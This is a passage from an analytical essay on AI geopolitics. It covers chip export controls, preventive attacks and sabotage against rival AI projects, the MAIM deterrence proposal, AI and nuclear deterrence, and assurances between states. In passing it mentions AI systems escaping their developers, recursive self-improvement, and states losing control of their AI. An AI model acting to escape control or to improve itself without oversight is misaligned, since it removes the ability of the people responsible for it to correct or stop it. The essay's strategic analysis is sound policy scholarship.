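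Some supporters also see the controls as a source of bargaining power, since China would like them lifted. This conflicts with using them to preserve a lead, because Washington would have to give up some of the lead to get anything in return. The exchange would also be risky, because China could abandon a promise of restraint after Nvidia had delivered the chips. Renting Chinese companies access to chips in other countries would be easier to reverse, because the supplier could cut off access after a breach. The November rule makes such an offer harder, though officials could still grant licences for it.

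Critics reply that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. Huang argues that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market, from which it could expand abroad as it did in 5G telecommunications. He would rather keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Mueller points to China's $47 billion semiconductor fund, launched in 2024, as part of its push for self-sufficiency. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware).

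The H20 episode counts against Huang's alternative. When Washington lifted its restrictions, Beijing discouraged purchases, so renewed access to American chips did not end China's drive for self-sufficiency. The controls may have helped create that drive, but removing them now might not undo it. Extra demand also can't raise Huawei's output much while it lacks memory chips. The critics' argument is stronger over a decade, because higher revenue could pay for the missing factories in that time.

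The controls also damage trust. China's foreign ministry called the remote-access rule "economic coercion" and said it went against an understanding between the two governments. In the race model described earlier, this added enmity could cancel out the safety gained from a larger lead. Trump and Xi still met that week, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" afterwards. But a meeting commits neither side to much, so this is only weak evidence that the two countries could agree on something more demanding while the controls remain.

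Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments could help settle part of this dispute, because it tests the argument about self-reliance. If Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 stays close to Epoch AI's forecast, the halt will not have helped Huawei much in the short run. If output rises far above the forecast, and Huawei's investment followed orders that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, the critics will have a much stronger case.

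The claim that the controls buy time depends on whether American developers slow down when their lead grows, which outsiders can observe. The controls' effect on cooperation is harder to judge, because both governments have reason to disguise what they would accept. A specific Chinese offer to limit frontier AI in return for chips would be the most informative sign. A Chinese refusal to discuss such limits until Washington lifted the controls would support the critics, though it could also be a bargaining tactic.

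## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI project?

A government that thought export controls were failing to slow a rival's AI project could attack the project by bombing data centres, cutting off their power, hacking the models or killing researchers. This would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The United States and China are unlikely to start a war for this reason while each can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine, as is a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, in which fear of the other side's AI makes leaders quicker to use force.

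### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some bargain that each would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to reach it. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival generous terms today, but it can't credibly promise to keep offering them, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise once it is strong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Robert Powell's 2006 work as the standard account of how a shift in power can make bargaining fail even when neither side has secrets.

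Suppose a leading state and a trailing state are dividing something worth 1 now and 5 later. The trailing state has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance once its rival has advanced AI. War would reduce the trailing state's payoff by 0.1, and the winner would take everything, now and later. The trailing state's expected payoff from fighting now is therefore 2.9 (half of 6, minus 0.1).

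If the trailing state waits, a later war would be worth only a tenth of 5, minus 0.1, or 0.4, so the leader would never need to concede more than that later. Even if the leader hands over all of today's prize, waiting is worth at most 1.4, so the trailing state attacks. The leader would concede more to avoid the war, but it could only promise further concessions in the future, when it would have no reason to keep its word.

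Now suppose that war costs 3, perhaps because it leads to nuclear retaliation. Fighting today is then worth nothing, and waiting is better as long as the trailing state gets any share of today's prize. A small increase in the cost would not make waiting better, because it would also weaken the trailing state's later threat to fight. The cost has to exceed 2 before any offer could make waiting worthwhile.

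The answer also changes with what leaders believe about AI:

| Assumptions | Fighting now | Waiting, at most |
|---|---|---|
| War costs 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| War costs 0.1, with only a 20% chance that AI shifts the balance | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| War costs 3 | 0 | 1 |
| War costs 3, and the later stakes are worth 10 | 2.5 | 1 |

A state may therefore choose not to attack, even if war would do it little harm, because it doubts that AI is important. If it believes strongly enough in AI's importance, it may think even a very destructive war is worthwhile. The example overstates the case for attacking in one respect, because it assumes that a war would end the rival's project permanently. If the rival could rebuild its data centres in two years, an attack would delay the project by only two years.

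### How likely is an attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, analyses three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the paper's account of when an attack is most likely in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. The risk is higher if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. All of these beliefs are disputed, and a leader would need to hold them firmly enough to risk nuclear war.

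Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a state would attack. They think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they see concrete evidence of it. They also find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and they note that an attack might not destroy the rival's programme.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, suggests in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China's leaders might even prefer to let the United States finish first. If they thought China would be better at using AGI, they could steal or copy the American work, and bombing it would be counterproductive. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A study that Patell and Guest quote provides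 some evidence against this last suggestion. It found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as an extension of American state power.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is plausible because a state that already has AGI no longer has to guess whether it works, and may believe that its new weapons would reduce its losses in a war. The winner of the race may therefore be more dangerous than the frightened state that is behind, though discussion of preventive attack often focuses on the latter.

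Other writers think an attack is much more likely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose proposal relies on threats of sabotage, at the opposite extreme from Burdette and other RAND researchers.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors include everything from covert hacking to strikes on data centres, whereas the low RAND estimate is for war. A government could consider war suicidal and still corrupt a rival's training run if it expected to escape blame. Karl Mueller points out that a state may try an attack that will probably fail if the attack has very little downside.

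A state might also accept a high risk of war if it were desperate enough. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take the same risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI is visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. This corresponds to the last row of the table.

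Some people in Washington already want to plan for an attack. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) urges the US government to rehearse how, and at what point, it might act to prevent China from building AGI. According to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, the think tank suggested military strikes and was widely criticized as reckless. CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and calls for talks with China, but Chinese officials may pay more attention to its discussion of intervention.

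In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was already in conflict with the United States, so the bombing is little evidence that a state would start a war over AI.

### Two earlier decisions

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman raise the problem with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. State Department planners argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which might only delay the programme. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb the next month.

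Israel made the opposite choice in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad. The reactor was a single, exposed target, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Even so, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and more determined effort to build a bomb.

An attack on American or Chinese AI would be harder than either, because both countries have nuclear weapons and many data centres, and a developer can keep copies of a model in several places. But leaders who expected a rival's superintelligence to leave them defenceless would find it harder to wait than American planners did in 1964, because those planners expected to remain far stronger than China after it got the bomb.

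### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons discourage a preventive attack by making war more destructive and by protecting a state that has fallen behind in other respects. Fearon, writing in the same RAND volume as Karl Mueller, gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. A trailing state has much less to fear from waiting if its nuclear weapons will still work after its rival has AGI.

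This protection depends on a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined whether AI could remove that ability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they described three ways this could happen. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever weapons survived.

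Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But radar barely penetrates seawater, the oceans are getting noisier, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

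China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks that can hide in tunnels or under netting. An attacker would need to find these at the same time as the submarines. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and its rival has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the rival has only a 33% chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

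A leader who wanted near certainty that such an attack would succeed would probably not get it. Nobody could test the attack in advance, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps all have to go right. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the opposite case. He argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The defence loses an arms race if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but it would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile. A country with a large AI lead could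 then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and enough satellites and underwater drones to track submarines and mobile launchers. More accurate missiles would also let it use smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks could reduce deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands.

This argument holds only if the lead is large and lasting. A rival only months behind would soon have similar tools. Even with cheaper engineering, the leader would still need factories and rocket launches, and other countries would see the satellites and interceptors going up. They could respond without matching the leader's spending. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields there.

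A very fast intelligence explosion would leave less time for such responses, and Lalwani accepts that this could change the analysis. Rendall and colleagues relay a more basic objection: people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies to such arguments that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, there would be infinitely many threats and no way to plan for them. He adds that racing would also make little sense, since no government could be trusted with such power. He has a point about planning, but a danger may still be real even if we don't know what it is.

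The evidence so far gives a state with a well-hidden nuclear force little reason to expect a rival to disarm it using AI in the next few years, but its leaders may not believe this.

### When fear is enough

Fearon worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears an imminent attack than about a planned first strike, which is probably not the greatest danger. A country that doubted its weapons would survive might decide to launch them as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, and a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), an outline of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument, warns that states may require fewer steps to launch if they think AI could disable their command systems.

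Countries can also respond by building more weapons. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are seeking to upgrade their arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in their deterrents. These upgrades could make a disarming strike harder, but each country may see the others' new weapons as a threat.

Clark observes that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI might become could make a preventive attack more likely, while saying nothing would leave leaders unprepared. Advisers could reduce the risk by also explaining AI's limits, particularly the difficulty of using it to disarm a nuclear state. Reassurance from the leading country might also help, if its rival believed it.

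### Taiwan

Taiwan is where AI seems most likely to contribute to a war between the United States and China. American developers depend on advanced chips made there, but export controls already deny China many of them, so China now has less to lose if production stops. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore serve as a preventive attack on American AI without a strike on American territory.

A move against Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an AI project that was close to success, because existing data centres would keep running. It would also damage China's own economy and might bring the United States into a war. China's leaders are more likely to act over Taiwan for political reasons, with AI affecting the timing. If they believed that AI would soon make American forces much better at defending the island, they would be under pressure to fight before the balance shifted, like the trailing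 state in the example.

Nuclear weapons may also protect Taiwan less well than they protect the American or Chinese homeland. Fearon thinks AI could help a country take territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. But he guesses that AI would help defenders more overall, since attackers have to expose themselves as they advance.

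A war over Taiwan could spread to AI projects even if neither side had originally meant to attack them. Karl Mueller notes that either side might strike the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Preventing such a war may therefore protect data centres as much as any agreement about AI would.

### Russia

Russia is unlikely to win an AI race, but it could destroy the winner with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on matters that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war. Russia's security depends heavily on its nuclear deterrent, so it has reason to fear any American or Chinese AI system that might take that deterrent away.

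Russia has responded to this kind of fear before. Fearon reports that American missile defences and the US withdrawal from the treaty limiting them seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances underwater, out of reach of missile defences. The Soviet Union also built a system called "dead hand" to help ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. Rendall and colleagues treat this system as a precedent for automated launch decisions, which might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

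Sabotage could appeal to Russia as well. Pimpale expects that a state falling far behind might disrupt its rival's chip supply or training runs, and warns that it would have to act before the most capable systems existed. The United States could not deter Russia just by threatening to damage Russian AI in return, because Russia has much less AI to lose. The United States would have to threaten something Russia values more, which would increase the risk of a wider war.

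An agreement between the United States and China would not necessarily reassure Russia. Russia would be safer, even if it had not signed, if the agreement stopped both countries from building systems that could threaten its nuclear forces. But it would have as much reason to fear these systems as before if the agreement only slowed their development or let the two countries develop them together. Pimpale doubts that a leading country would accept limits that benefited only the country behind it, so Russia may have to rely on its nuclear weapons to make others take its fears into account.

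## Can the threat of sabotage keep rivals from building superintelligence?

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence could threaten to wreck the project before it succeeds. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterring rivals with such threats in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, when neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

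Threats of sabotage could probably slow a superintelligence project and might push rivals into negotiating, but they are unlikely to prevent superintelligence for long. Governments would struggle to tell how far a rival's project had progressed, sabotage might not stop it, and a state that gave in would want some assurance that its rival would stop too.

### A description and a plan

Hendrycks and his co-authors presented MAIM as both a description of the world and a plan for improving it. They argued that great powers already have the means and the motive to disrupt each other's AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies also have weak security and a fragile supply of chips. The motive is fear that a rival with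 sole control of superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, possibly starting an intelligence explosion. A rival that was spying on the project would respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating one step at a time would give the other state a chance to back down.

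The plan is to keep AI projects vulnerable while making sabotage less likely to start a war. States would tell each other which projects they found threatening and how they might respond. They would leave ordinary AI services alone, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also avoid fortifying their projects in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance, and would gradually supplement spying with inspections.

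Besides deterrence, *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups, and for competitiveness, which includes making more AI chips in the United States. Deterrence and nonproliferation can conflict, because security that stops terrorists from stealing a model also makes it harder for a rival government to watch or disrupt the project. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that supporters of MAIM may therefore not want developers to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity.

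### What deterrence requires

Deterrence works when a state believes that crossing a line would cost it more than it would gain. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests MAIM against seven conditions for this in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare it with nuclear deterrence feature by feature. Five conditions cover most of the dispute:

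| Condition | Nuclear attack | Superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | Launching a nuclear weapon | Somewhere between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them |
| A way to see it crossed | Sensors detect missiles in flight | Most progress happens out of sight, inside companies |
| Time to respond | Surviving weapons can retaliate after an attack | Sabotage has to come before the project succeeds |
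| A credible threat | Retaliation would almost certainly be devastating | Sabotage could fail or start a war |
| A reward for complying | A state that does not attack avoids destruction | A state that stops may fall behind one that does not |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the nuclear comparison misleading. Under MAD, a state threatens revenge after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disable a project before the project becomes dangerous. A state that relies on MAIM therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, since a developer fears losing its project either way. These points answer two of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, that AI attacks are hard to trace and that a state might be unable to retaliate.

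But the difference makes two other conditions harder to meet. A nuclear power can wait until it is certain that an attack has happened and still carry out its threat, but a state that waits for certainty about a rival's superintelligence may be too late to act, so it needs good information early. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike the United States, China or Russia, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

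### Where is the line?

A government could approach a full recursion in many small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Abecassis adds that AI tends to improve in many areas at once. A company that trained a better programming model would probably also get a better AI researcher, even if it had no thought of automating its research. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can keep improving it after training ends.

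Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can deter without being exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. Governments could clarify their red lines through regular talks, and if those failed, minor acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

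This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM has no red lines at all, but infrastructure is an easier case than AI. Everybody would notice if a cyberattack shut down a country's power grid, and the attacker would gain little from testing the limit. A developer that increased the share of research done by AI from 40% to 60% might gain a great deal, and its rival might not notice.

A recursion is also a very late place to draw the line. Abecassis thinks permitted uses, such as AI that writes software, might be only a short step from a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He would rather draw the line at the construction of advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are much easier to see. But that would mean giving up many harmless uses of AI, and the United States and China already have large data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states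 may need earlier lines if a recursion turns out to be too fast, but they don't explain how to persuade states to give up that much.

### Can governments see how close a rival is?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the threat of sabotage often can't keep rivals from building superintelligence, because states may not detect a rival's progress. Spies and satellites are fairly good at finding data centres and tracking shipments of chips. They are worse at detecting a better algorithm, a new model design or a way to learn from less data, any of which could matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its success had surprised them.

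Even an intelligence agency that knew what to look for might miss a rival's progress toward superintelligence, because progress could come in sudden bursts and the agency would have to watch many companies, some of which work at several sites. The United States may find this monitoring harder than China does, because American companies have been careless about security and the Chinese state has more freedom to hunt for spies. Chinese companies do reveal a lot by publishing their models, though they could stop.

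Spying can increase tension, because a spy who learns how advanced a project is may also learn how to copy it. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide or lie about its progress.

Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, take this for a superintelligence project and sabotage it. Or it might miss a Chinese breakthrough and do nothing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun a recursion, and that an intelligence agency would detect a real one 90% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. Only about 32% of its alarms would be correct. If the agency demanded stronger evidence, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real projects.

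If each side knows that the other faces this problem, both may feel pressure to act early. A government might expect its rival to attack as soon as the rival suspects a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by Rand researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises the related concern that states could escalate by sabotaging a project prematurely on the basis of poor intelligence.

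Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they see this as a danger of any race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would reduce it by encouraging states to talk and be more open with each other. They may be right, but deterrence fails if a state expects to cross the threshold for sabotage unnoticed, while a race can continue even when nobody knows who is ahead.

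*Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because without inspections a state can't see what it is threatening to punish, so its threat isn't credible. The argument isn't entirely circular, since spies will always learn something, and a government with an innocent project may open it to inspectors to avoid a mistaken attack. But a government would do that only if it believed its rival would attack on suspicion alone, and threatening such an attack is a very dangerous way to obtain inspections.

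### Would sabotage work?

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a determined state but not stop it. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier version of a model if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, a famous cyberweapon, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides' AI programmes but did not stop them. Such games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread it across many sites.

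Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a rival's options could also narrow. Companies and governments will probably protect their most valuable AI projects better as the stakes rise, perhaps using AI to find and fix weaknesses. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, a rival could threaten only missile strikes, and would have to choose between accepting the project and risking nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

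Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project from sabotage takes money and time that its developer could have spent on research, so the threat slows the project even if nobody carries it out. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification. A delay of six months or a year could be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or to improve alignment, but much less so if they used it to fortify their data centres.

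Their treatment of fortified projects is less convincing. If a rival strengthened its defences and refused to negotiate despite repeated warnings, they would take this as enough to confirm its belligerent intentions. But a company might improve its security to keep out criminals or to stop its own AI from escaping. American developers had strong reasons to do both after the incidents of 2026, and Chinese officials could easily have mistaken the tighter security for preparation for a race. Jervis's security dilemma applies here too, because measures that make AI safer at home could make a rival more nervous and leave it with only its most violent options.

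### Would the threat be believed?

China might hesitate to sabotage an American project for fear of American retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Washington could also try to escape MAIM by fortifying its projects, hiding their progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney admit this would be risky but doubt it would clearly be riskier than MAIM without agreed lines.

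Most people also see training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an outrage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and colleagues describe threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the same words fit an attempt to dominate the world, that preventing such an attempt is self-defence, and that norms will change as governments understand the danger. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But norms would have to change in both countries before anyone built superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that MAIM deters only states whose leaders already believe that their rivals fear superintelligence enough to act.

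In his review, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He considers each step likely, but multiplying his guesses gives only about a 25% chance that all three happen.

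### What does a state gain by stopping?

Rehman and colleagues argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from trying to build superintelligence. If the worst result of continuing is that a rival destroys the project, and the state can only avoid this by shutting the project down itself, it loses the project either way and may as well continue.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and that trying to build it costs 10. The table shows how high the chance of successful sabotage must be to make stopping the better choice.

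| If the state fails or stops | Sabotage only | Sabotage plus a punishment worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival also holds back | 90% | 64% |
| Its rival goes on to dominate it, a loss of 200 | 97% | 85% |

To deter a rival, sabotage alone has to be almost certain to succeed. Threatening further punishment, such as sanctions or attacks on other targets, makes deterrence much easier but also makes war more likely. Abecassis distinguishes between denial, which makes an action fail, and punishment, which harms whoever takes the action even if it succeeds. He thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment, the more dangerous of the two.

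Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. Rivals could reserve their most serious threats for the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, to push the state towards safer ones. This improves the proposal, because a state that can keep most of its AI programme has something to lose by using the riskiest methods. It also limits what MAIM can achieve, since a state might still reach superintelligence by a slower route.

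The bottom row of the table shows why a threat needs an accompanying assurance. A state that expects its rival to overtake it has little reason to stop. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. Each side would then need to check that the other was keeping to the bargain.

Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives that rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States better able to withstand a rival reaching AGI. If leaders expected their country to survive coming second, they would have less reason to sabotage the front-runner.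 However, resilience does little to stop a rival from losing control of its AI.

### Less time to react

Abecassis worries that a recursion could finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections, which would leave rivals plenty of time to intervene. Developments inside AI companies in 2026 have weakened this reply.

By late November 2026, nobody had crossed the line as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, because AI had not completely taken over research. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that Anthropic was delegating a growing share of its development work to AI agents, but that no AI had yet developed its own successor without people. Partly automated research can still shorten the time available, because it speeds up progress before the line is crossed and lets a developer approach it gradually.

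Suppose a project would need 12 months to go from the first signs of a recursion to a decisive advantage. A rival needs four months to confirm what is happening and three to choose and prepare a response, which leaves five months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of research, the project needs only six months and the rival is a month too late. METR estimated about that speedup for Anthropic. At the low end of its range, 1.3 times, the rival would still have about two months to spare. Nobody knows whether 12 months is realistic, but the example shows that a modest acceleration can use up the entire margin.

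Faster research also makes a short lead more valuable. If progress doubles in speed, a rival six months behind has as large a capability gap to close as a rival 12 months behind had before. Outsiders may also be judging an old model, since companies use their best systems internally before releasing them. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model to develop better ones would give a foreign government very little warning, even if that government knew when the wait began.

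Governments might need less time if they prepared their responses in advance or used AI to analyse intelligence more quickly, but both steps would also make it easier to act on a false alarm. The difficulty of seeing a rival's progress in time is the least well answered objection to MAIM, and automation is making it more serious.

### Wang's warning in 2026

Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published the essay *Superintelligence is Arriving* on 22 November 2026. The day before, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Raj (2026) reported that mathematicians were still checking the proof. Wang argued that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than such a problem, so AI could soon automate it. He thought models still lacked specialised know-how, infrastructure and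 experimentation.

He doubted that people could keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He also criticised the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only remaining task. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his call for the whole industry to leave its "default path".

Wang put more weight on conflict between states in 2025, when he, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that a nation about to gain superintelligence would be a national security emergency for its rivals, who might threaten sabotage. The passages TheWrap quotes from his new essay don't mention rival states or sabotage. He has not retracted MAIM, and he still sees self-improving AI as the central danger. But in 2025 he wanted governments to deter dangerous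 projects, and in 2026 he wanted companies to avoid starting them. His job may have influenced this change, since Meta's own superintelligence project is the kind that MAIM would make a target.

In a follow-up post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang noted that Mark Zuckerberg had called on AI companies to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI recursively. A limit on computing power for recursive improvement could give MAIM a threshold for sabotage that is earlier and easier to state than full automation. But a foreign government would find it hard to tell from outside a data centre whether the chips were serving customers or improving AI.

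## Can a leading state convince its rivals that it will not use AI against them?

A state may attack a rival's AI project because it fears what the rival will do with the finished system. The leading state could address that fear by promising never to use AI to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest, researchers at two AI policy institutes, examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. They think this would be very hard if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and want to use it against them. Rivals will probably be less sure, so even a promise they half believe could help prevent a war.

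### What the promise covers

The promise is much narrower than an agreement to stop or slow AI development. The United States could still build the world's most powerful systems and keep them to itself. The promise would only rule out using them to threaten another country's survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". The strategy could therefore appeal to a government that refuses to give up its lead.

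Rivals could still dispute what counts as keeping the promise. The United States partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as defence of another country, and Patell and Guest note that a government could excuse trampling in the same way. Chinese officials might well ask whether the promise would still hold in a war over Taiwan.

### Why a doubtful promise can still help

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival gives a 50% chance to each of three things: that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would then use it to trample others. The rival then sees a 12.5% chance of all three. If American assurances halve the last chance to 25%, the combined chance falls to 6.25%.

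An appendix to Patell and Guest's paper implies a simple rule for when a rival would rather wait than fight:

highest danger a rival will accept = cost of war ÷ loss from trampling

If a rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being trampled, it will accept up to a 10% danger of being trampled. It would attack at 12.5% but not at 6.25%, so assurances that modestly change its view of American intentions would prevent the war. A rival that was already certain of the first two things would see a 50% danger. The same assurances would reduce this only to 25%, and it would still attack.

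Under the same rule, reassurance is likely to fall short against covert sabotage. If the rival would lose 50 in a war between nuclear powers, it would not start one in any of these cases, with or without a promise. But if it would lose only 2 by carrying out covert sabotage, it would accept a danger of no more than 2%, and assurances that prevented a war would not prevent the sabotage.

Some rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, so they would need to trust the promise only until then. On the other hand, their doubts about AI could disappear as it improves. If the first two chances rose to 90% each, the danger would be about 20% even with the assurances.

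### Four ways to make a promise costly

Any government can say it means no harm, so rivals look for costly signals, which are actions whose drawbacks would deter a state with hostile intentions. Patell and Guest use four categories from the political scientist Kai Quek.

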